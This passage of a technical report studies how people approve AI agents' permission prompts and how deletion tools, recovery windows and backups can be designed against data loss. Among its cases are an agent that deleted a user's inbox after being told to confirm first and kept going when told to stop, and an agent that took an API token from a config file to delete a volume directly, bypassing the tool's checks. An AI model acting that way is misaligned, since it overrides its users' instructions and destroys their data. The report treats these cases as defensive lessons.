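There is less evidence about undoing actions, and it comes mostly from the interviews. Salerno and colleagues conclude that people consider whether they can reverse an action as well as what type of action it is. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an agent called OpenClaw, is consistent with this. High stakes alone did not make the students withdraw their trust and want to confirm an action. Irreversibility or visibility to outsiders seemed to matter more, but the study could not separate the two because the tasks differed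 in several ways at once.

If people care whether a deletion can be undone, they have to guess when a prompt leaves this out. A cautious person may refuse to let an agent move files to the trash, while a trusting one may approve a permanent deletion because they assume the files will go to the trash.

The survey probably makes practitioners look more careful than they are. In the Android study, 57% of survey respondents said they had rejected an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of interviewees could describe a time they had done so. A third of Salerno's respondents admitted they had become less careful about requests. The paper also cites a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of its prompts. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but a dangerous request then looks much like the many that people have already approved.

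### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured what people do with such requests. In August 2026, 113 adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. The user's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for.

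Each participant used one of three arrangements:

- **Approving each action:** the participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Automatic handling:** a model had decided in advance which actions could go ahead without asking. It let through 8 of the required actions and referred the other 10 actions to the participant, including all 7 unrequested ones.
- **Rules written in advance:** before the day began, the participant chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories, one of which was "delete something".

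| | Approving each action | Automatic handling | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Required actions blocked | 5.9% | 3.1% | At least 2.9% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested permanent deletion that went ahead | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 22 of 35 (63%) |

(The last figure for blocked required actions counts only those that "never" rules stopped. Participants could also refuse actions when asked.)

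Participants who wrote rules let through more unrequested actions than those who approved each action, by 20 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference between writing rules and automatic handling was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Not every unrequested action was harmful. For example, most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight.

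The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Before the task, Yan had asked participants about similar actions. Those who had answered "never" were later prompted about that action in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24.

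The unrequested deletion was of an old work timesheet. More than a third of participants approved it, even though the prompt read "Permanently delete an old work timesheet". They may have thought the timesheet was worthless, or not cared because it was imaginary.

Among participants who wrote rules, 29 chose to have the assistant ask before deleting anything, and 17 of them approved the timesheet's deletion. Yan's totals imply that five of the other six had allowed deletions automatically and one had banned them, which gives the 22 in the table. Because only one person had banned deletion, the gap is unlikely to arise just from cautious people never seeing the prompt. But the gap is based on a single file and a few dozen people, and the experiment doesn't show why those who wrote rules approved more.

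The deletion category was also very broad. The assistant's required tasks included moving a promotional email to the trash and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Participants could allow these without interruption only through a rule that also covered permanent deletion. This is much like giving an agent a single deletion tool whose `permanent` setting the user never sees.

Participants saw the same description of each action in all three arrangements, so the experiment compares ways of making decisions and does not test wording. Some prompts mentioned the trash or permanence and others did not, but they concerned different items, and the assistant had a reason to delete only some of them. Yan suggests varying the wording in future work.

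In a real product, software would also have to work out which tools a rule covers. Yan built a program that does this by reading a tool's name, description and parameters. In a simulation with 120 tools, many chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. That figure covers all kinds of action, including spending and sending as well as deleting. When the program classified ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels on different runs. A person could therefore forbid deletion in plain language and still lose data through a tool with a vague description.

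An instruction to the agent gives even less protection. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

### Changing what the prompt shows

No published experiment seems to have varied the wording of an agent's deletion prompt and measured what people then approve. The closest study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), tests how much information a prompt should contain. It covers email, shared documents and purchasing, and has no separate result for deletions.

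In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the full invoice records into a file, then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what happened earlier. Grigorev was in a similar position when he let his agent run `terraform destroy` without noticing that the state file had been replaced.

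Eighty volunteers each used one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
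| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for its effect included zero. The adjusted difference between the last two rows was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People took about twice as long to answer the fuller prompts as the shortest one, and they also turned down slightly more legitimate requests with the fuller prompts.

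For a deletion, the equivalent facts would include the folder's name, the forty documents inside it and whether anyone could restore them. The experiment gives some reason to expect that adding these facts would prevent mistakes, though even with the best prompt people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. On average, half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which probably kept them more alert than people are in ordinary use.

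## How to describe and build a deletion tool

Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt contained more facts. For a deletion tool, the developer who writes its name, description and replies has to supply those facts. `volume_delete`, a published tool for Railway, is a useful test case because its developer put some effort into the description but didn't say whether the deletion is permanent. No known data loss involves this tool.

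### A recommended backup that the server cannot make

`volume_delete` belongs to an unofficial MCP server for managing a Railway account. Its description on Glama begins "Delete a volume from a service" and includes "storage cleanup" among its recommended uses. It also lists "temporary data removal" as something the tool is not for, which a careful reader could take as a hint that the data won't come back. The description has no plainer statement about whether the deletion is permanent, and the tool has no annotations.

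The description then advises using `volume_backup` first. An agent can't do this, because the server has no tool of that name. *railway-mcp* (jason-tan-swe) defines four volume tools, which list, create, rename and delete volumes. The complete list in Glama's *railway-mcp* has 38 tools, and none makes backups. The descriptions also name at least three other tools that don't exist: `project_update`, `deployment_wait` and `service_create_from_template`. A short script that compared the names in the descriptions with the server's tool list would catch all four.

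An agent might find another way to make the backup, through Railway's API or the `create-service-backup` tool on Railway's official MCP server. But the backup would not protect against this deletion, because Railway deletes a volume's backups along with the volume.

In April 2026, an agent that backed up a volume and then deleted the volume through the API would have lost both immediately. Today it would lose both after 48 hours. Advice to make a backup before deleting could therefore do harm, since an agent that believes it has a backup has less reason to check whether it picked the right volume.

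### Rewriting the tool line by line

The rewrite below answers the four questions from the start of the report. The third column describes Railway's behaviour since the start of May 2026, when Railway added the 48-hour window to the API call. The last column shows what an accurate description would have needed to include a month earlier.

| Part of the tool | Published text | Rewrite for today | The same line in April 2026 |
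|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `volume_delete` | `schedule_volume_deletion` | `permanently_delete_volume` |
| What the call removes | "Delete a volume from a service" | Deletes a volume and all its data in every environment. | No difference |
| What else goes | No mention | Also deletes its backups. | No difference |
| Whether restoration is possible | "Not for: Temporary data removal" | The volume becomes unusable at once, and Railway erases it after 48 hours. | Railway erases the volume at once. |
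| Who can restore it | No mention | Before then, a workspace admin can restore it from an emailed link, but this server cannot. | No customer can restore it. Only dashboard deletions have a 48-hour window. |
| Advice on backups | "Use volume_backup first" | Copy anything worth keeping outside Railway first. | No difference |
| `volumeId` | "ID of the volume to delete" | ID shown by `volume_list`. | No difference |
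| `volumeName` | Absent | Name shown beside that ID. The server refuses a mismatch. | No difference |
| `environments` | Absent | Every environment where the user wants the data gone. The server refuses if the volume holds data in any other. | No difference |

The word "schedule" could suggest that the volume keeps working until the deadline, so the description has to rule that out. Railway's reference entry doesn't make clear whether "in every environment" is accurate, so a developer should try the call on a disposable volume before publishing that phrase.

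The rewrite drops the three recommended uses: removing unused storage, storage cleanup and resource management. They amount to the same use, and they encourage an agent to delete a volume that it has already decided, perhaps wrongly, is unused.

The two new parameters work differently from a `confirm` argument, which a model can fill in without learning anything. `environments` requires the model to state which environments it expects the deletion to affect, and the server can check the answer. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. It would presumably have entered "staging", and the server would have found production data and refused the deletion.

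`volumeName` is a weaker check. It catches a mistyped or invented ID, but it would not have saved the database that antjanlaban lost, because someone who picks the wrong volume from a list will also copy that volume's name. It also helps people review a deletion, because approval prompts often show only a tool's name and arguments, and a person is more likely to recognise `postgres-data` than a string of random characters.

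The tool's reply needs rewriting too. In the code on Glama, a successful call returns "Volume deleted successfully". A more useful reply would be:

```text
Volume postgres-data (1.7 GB; staging, production) is now unusable.
Railway will erase it on 7 December 2026 at 16:20 UTC.
Until then, a workspace admin can restore it from the emailed link
or the activity feed.
It will stay in volume_list until then. Do not repeat this call.
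```

Each line addresses a problem a Railway customer has had. The last one is there because meirelon kept deleting a volume that was still listed. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg described a similar case in which the API returned `true` twice but the volume remained. The activity feed is included because, in *Cannot restore my volume*, injung got no response from the emailed link and restored the volume from the feed instead.

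If possible, the server should use a deadline supplied by Railway instead of calculating one, because Railway's date would stay correct if the company changed the window. Railway evidently records this date, since a volume list posted in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* includes a "Deletes on" date.

In April, the reply would have had to state that Railway had erased the volume and its backups, and that the customer could not restore them. Someone who read that within seconds of the deletion could at least have contacted Railway straight away.

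### The cost of twenty more words

The rewritten description has 50 words, 20 more than the published one. Only tools that can destroy something need the extra text. This server has six deletion tools among its 38, so rewriting all six descriptions this way would add about 120 words. Every request that includes the tool definitions would carry those words, so a developer with hundreds of tools could reasonably object to lengthening every description.

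A tool description can state the most important fact, that deletion is permanent, in one line. Akamai's *Delete a volume*, the reference page for another cloud provider's equivalent call, describes deletion as a destructive action that "cannot be undone".

Glama, which rates tool descriptions, gave the published text 5 out of 5 for conciseness because "every sentence earns its place". It gave the same text 3 out of 5 for disclosing behaviour, partly because the text doesn't state whether deletion is permanent. The conciseness score is generous for a description that gives three names for one use and refers to a missing tool. A developer who needs to save space should cut lines like those first, and remove the explanation of what the tool destroys and who can restore it only as a last resort.

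### One tool for the trash, another for erasing

The invented workspace tool `remove_item` could become three tools: `delete_item_to_trash`, `restore_item` and `erase_item_permanently`.

When moving an item to the trash and permanently deleting it are separate tools, the surrounding software can treat them differently, so a company can give an agent the first tool but not the second. Separate tools also prevent a problem with tools like CData's, where repeating a call permanently deletes what the first call moved to the trash.

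Tool names matter because users ask agents to "delete" things. On the Gmail server described earlier, that word matches the name of the tool that deletes permanently. The name `delete_item_to_trash` instead uses "delete" for the recoverable action and makes clear that the item goes to the trash. A model can use `erase_item_permanently` when someone asks for personal data to be gone today.

This goes against Anthropic's advice to merge related operations so that the model has fewer tools to choose from. The advice makes sense for reading and renaming, where a wrong choice does little harm. For deletion, it seems worth adding one or two tools to the list to be able to block one of them.

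The trash should be the default. Abdelwahab, explaining why Railway added its grace period, blames accidental deletions on the tools people use rather than on their skill. A recovery window also helps whoever makes the mistake, including a script that reads no descriptions. It has costs, though:

- The deleted item may still occupy its name. injung first noticed the problem when Railway refused to create a new volume called `cache-volume`.
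- Someone has to pay for the storage, and personal data stays on the system longer.
- The window covers deletion only. denseflux, in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, reports that an agent connected a new program to the production database by mistake and overwrote it. Nobody had deleted anything, so there was nothing in the trash to restore.

Restoring also needs its own permission. Roboflow lets workspaces control who can trash and who can restore each kind of item. A developer who lets an agent trash items but not restore them should say so in the tool's description, so that the agent doesn't promise a user an undo it can't carry out.

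### Where to put the critical fact

Warnings in a tool's result affected the newest models far more than warnings in its description, as Zhao and colleagues found. For a deletion, the result that matters most is the one the model reads just before it deletes. A developer can build that moment into the tool by requiring a preview. For the folder from the start of the report, a preview might return this:

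```json
{
  "preview_id": "pv_88",
  "folder": "2025 projects",
  "documents": 40,
  "last_edited": "yesterday, by another user",
  "shared_with": 6,
  "restorable_until": "4 January 2027"
}
```

`delete_item_to_trash` would then accept only a current `preview_id`, and the server would refuse the call if the folder's contents had changed since the preview. A model can set `confirm` to true before looking at anything, but it can't invent a valid preview ID, so a valid ID guarantees that the list reached the model. A person may still not have seen the list, so an erasure that needs human consent also needs an approval prompt that shows the same facts and is outside the model's control.

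Railway has adopted part of this design. The version of its MCP server that runs on the user's own computer includes a `remove_volume` tool, which returns a preview and then requires `confirm: true`. The model can still skip the preview if the server accepts a first call that already contains the confirmation.

A preview requires an extra call and takes up context. For a folder with ten thousand documents, a count and the few most recently edited documents would be enough. The preview has to come from the service's live data, because a tool description can't include a number that varies by folder.

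Repeated warnings create a different problem. If all six deletion tools on the Railway server began with "WARNING: destructive action", neither a model nor a person could tell from the warning which calls were serious. Railway's own advice has a milder version of this problem, since its list of destructive actions to review carefully includes both `redeploy` and `remove_volume`.

Specific facts should hold attention better than capital letters because they differ between calls, though no experiment has tested this for deletions. Asking for approval less often is more dependable. If moving a folder to the trash needs no approval, a request to permanently erase one stands out.

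### Keeping the text accurate

A precise description goes out of date more easily than a vague one. After Railway's change, "Deletes a volume" was still true, but the phrase "permanently delete" on Railway's own reference page no longer was.

A developer can limit the harm from outdated descriptions by sorting facts by how often they change, which works better than keeping the description vague. The description can state that a recovery window exists and who can use it. The preview and the reply can give the exact deadline, fetched from the service at the time. If the developer's own company sets the window, the code that enforces it and the text that mentions it can both use the same stored number.

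Documentation can contradict itself, so rereading it is not enough. Railway's Postgres guide includes a warning that restoring a backup removes any newer ones, but according to Railway's backups page, the newer backups remain on the previous volume, which stays in the project. To describe a restore tool accurately, a developer would have to create two backups, restore the older one and check whether the newer one still exists.

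A script could run that kind of test every week. It would create a disposable item, delete it through the tool, try to restore it, and alert the developer if the result no longer matched the description. This would have caught both Railway's change and Roboflow's, even though neither altered the code of the tools that call those services.

### Five classes of reversibility

MCP's labels can't distinguish moving a file to the trash from erasing it. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi proposed Reversibility Classes, a scale that makes this distinction. A developer or administrator assigns each tool a class from R0 to R4 and records the reason. The examples below are tools from Waghmare and Sufi's registry.

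| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the model | `git_diff_staged` shows changes that are ready to commit | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | `git_commit`, since a reset normally undoes a commit | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | `create_table`, since dropping the table can leave a small internal table behind | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
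| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | `git_reset`, which can lose the exact version of a file that someone had staged | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | `write_query`, which changes a database and commits the change at once | Never act without a person's authorisation |

R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration given earlier. After a Railway volume deletion, the earlier state now survives in full for 48 hours, but a workspace administrator has to restore it, so an agent can't do so unaided. Customers may also have noticed the outage. The deletion therefore belongs in R3, although the same call belonged in R4 in April 2026.

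The class depends on the tool and who is acting, and it can also depend on the arguments. A tool starts with the class of its worst effect, and a rule can lower that for a narrowly defined safe form. A Google Drive tool could be R4 in general but R1 when `permanent` is false and the agent can restore the file. Unclassified tools count as R4.

### How the classes compare with MCP's labels

Waghmare and Sufi found usable MCP labels for 481 of the 536 tools in their registry and translated these labels into classes. Read-only tools became R0. Of the rest, open-world tools became R4, closed-world tools labelled destructive became R3, and other closed-world tools became R1. The resulting class differed from the one in the registry for 118 of the 481 tools (24.5%).

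That average combines two very different rates. The translated labels matched the registry for 280 of the 303 tools that the registry puts in R0, but for only 83 (47%) of the 178 tools that change something. MCP's labels are therefore good at identifying tools that only read, but they differ from the registry about half the time on how recoverable a change is.

The labels gave a higher class than the registry for 85 tools and a lower one for 33, so most disagreements were on the cautious side. If software asked for approval from R2 upwards, using the labels instead of the registry would have added approval requests for 41 tools and removed them for 20.

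These figures compare the labels with draft judgments, which are unreliable. Sufi reviewed a sample and agreed with the draft on only 75 of the 148 tools he rated. He chose a higher class for 67 and a lower one for 6. An AI system had suggested most of his ratings, and in at least one case it overlooked an option that writes a file. The researchers had planned to compare three people's ratings but did not.

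The classes didn't reduce the number of prompts either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. Asking before every change would have produced 1,895 prompts, compared with 1,904 for their system, which also tracks what the agent has read. This test provides no evidence that reversibility ratings will relieve approval fatigue.

### What happened when they tried the undo

The recovery experiments provide stronger evidence because the researchers carried out the actions and then tried to reverse them. Besides the shared-file test described earlier, they ran experiments with six tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program.

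Undoing an ordinary Git commit restored everything that was measured. During an unfinished merge, the same undo lost the markers that record the merge. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

In SQLite, dropping a table that the agent had just created returned the database to its starting state. If someone else had added a row in the meantime, that row was deleted too, and the database still matched its starting state. A restore test that only compares the database before and after would pass a procedure that destroys other people's work. The weekly test suggested above should therefore include a change by a second user.

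Closing a browser tab can delete an unsaved draft. In tests, reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in an editor with formatting buttons did not come back in any of the three browsers. No single promise about recovery would therefore be accurate for every use of a "close tab" tool.

Those cases show that having an undo command isn't enough reason to put a tool in R1. They were selected cases on invented data, so they can't be used to estimate how often an undo fails.

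### POLAR's search for a way back

A class is a judgment someone makes in advance. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to work out, when each call is made, whether a sequence of other calls could reverse it.

People first write down how each tool's effects can be undone. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR looks for undo steps that the system's current state allows and gives each step $u$ a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1. An exact inverse keeps the confidence weight $w$ that its author assigned. A step that only compensates, such as a cancellation with a fee, gets $w(1 - w_{loss})$, so a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 give 0.81. An irreversible effect gets zero. The score for a whole sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step:

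$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

Undo steps with scores of 1, 0.99 and 0.81 therefore give an overall score of 0.81, which passes the threshold of 0.80, so the call goes ahead. If one effect is irreversible, the score falls to zero, and POLAR blocks the call and reports which step was responsible.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but gpt-oss-120B's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The calls POLAR blocked most often for that model were returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which customers often have good reason to request.

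The airline gains may not come from the search. In a separate test on one model, the researchers left POLAR with only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, and the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A rule that just blocks changes might have done as well. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

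Both systems depend on people describing each tool correctly. POLAR can combine several undo steps, which a fixed class can't, but it doesn't run them to check that they work. For a company with only a few deletion tools, testing a restore takes less work than using either system and shows directly whether the deletion can be undone.

### Safeguards that have to lie elsewhere

These measures help only if the agent uses the tool. According to Glama's page, the Railway server needs an API token with full access to the account, and the setup instructions place the token in the client program's configuration file. An agent that can read that file could send `volumeDelete` itself, as the agent at PocketOS did, and bypass the rewritten description, the `environments` check and the preview.

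The agent's credentials should not allow permanent deletion, whatever tools it has. The browser login for Railway's official server helps, because it limits the agent to chosen projects and issues short-lived tokens. The online version of the server also lists no tool for deleting a volume, though its general-purpose `railway-agent` tool accepts requests in plain language. Even so, Railway recommends using the server in non-critical environments where possible.

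The recovery window belongs in the storage service so that it applies to every caller, as Railway's now does. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) announced a similar feature for AWS's virtual disks, with a retention period that the customer sets. A recovered disk keeps its permissions and encryption and includes data written since the last snapshot.

Backups have to cover what the window doesn't. Railway's Postgres guide describes several kinds, and they protect against different losses:

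| What happens | What can bring the data back |
|---|---|
| Someone deletes the wrong volume and notices within 48 hours | The recovery window |
| Someone deletes the wrong volume and notices a week later | An offsite copy |
| An agent drops a table or overwrites rows | Point-in-time recovery, which can return the database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks |
| An agent wipes the volume or deletes the whole project | An offsite copy |

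The customer has to turn on point-in-time recovery before the loss, and it can't restore data to a time before it was turned on. denseflux's plan didn't include volume backups, and denseflux learned from Railway's automated reply that the company doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions".

"Offsite" should also mean somewhere the agent can't delete from. The guide's worked example stores the copies in a bucket in the same Railway project, although it mentions storage outside Railway as an alternative. Railway's local MCP server has a `remove_bucket` tool, so an agent with enough access could delete the database and then the copies. Keeping a copy in a separate account, under credentials the agent never holds, avoids that risk.

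The guide recommends restoring a copy into a scratch database on a schedule and recording how long the restore took and how old the data was. Such a test would have shown Crane, before any agent touched the volume, that the newest copy he could restore by himself was three months old.
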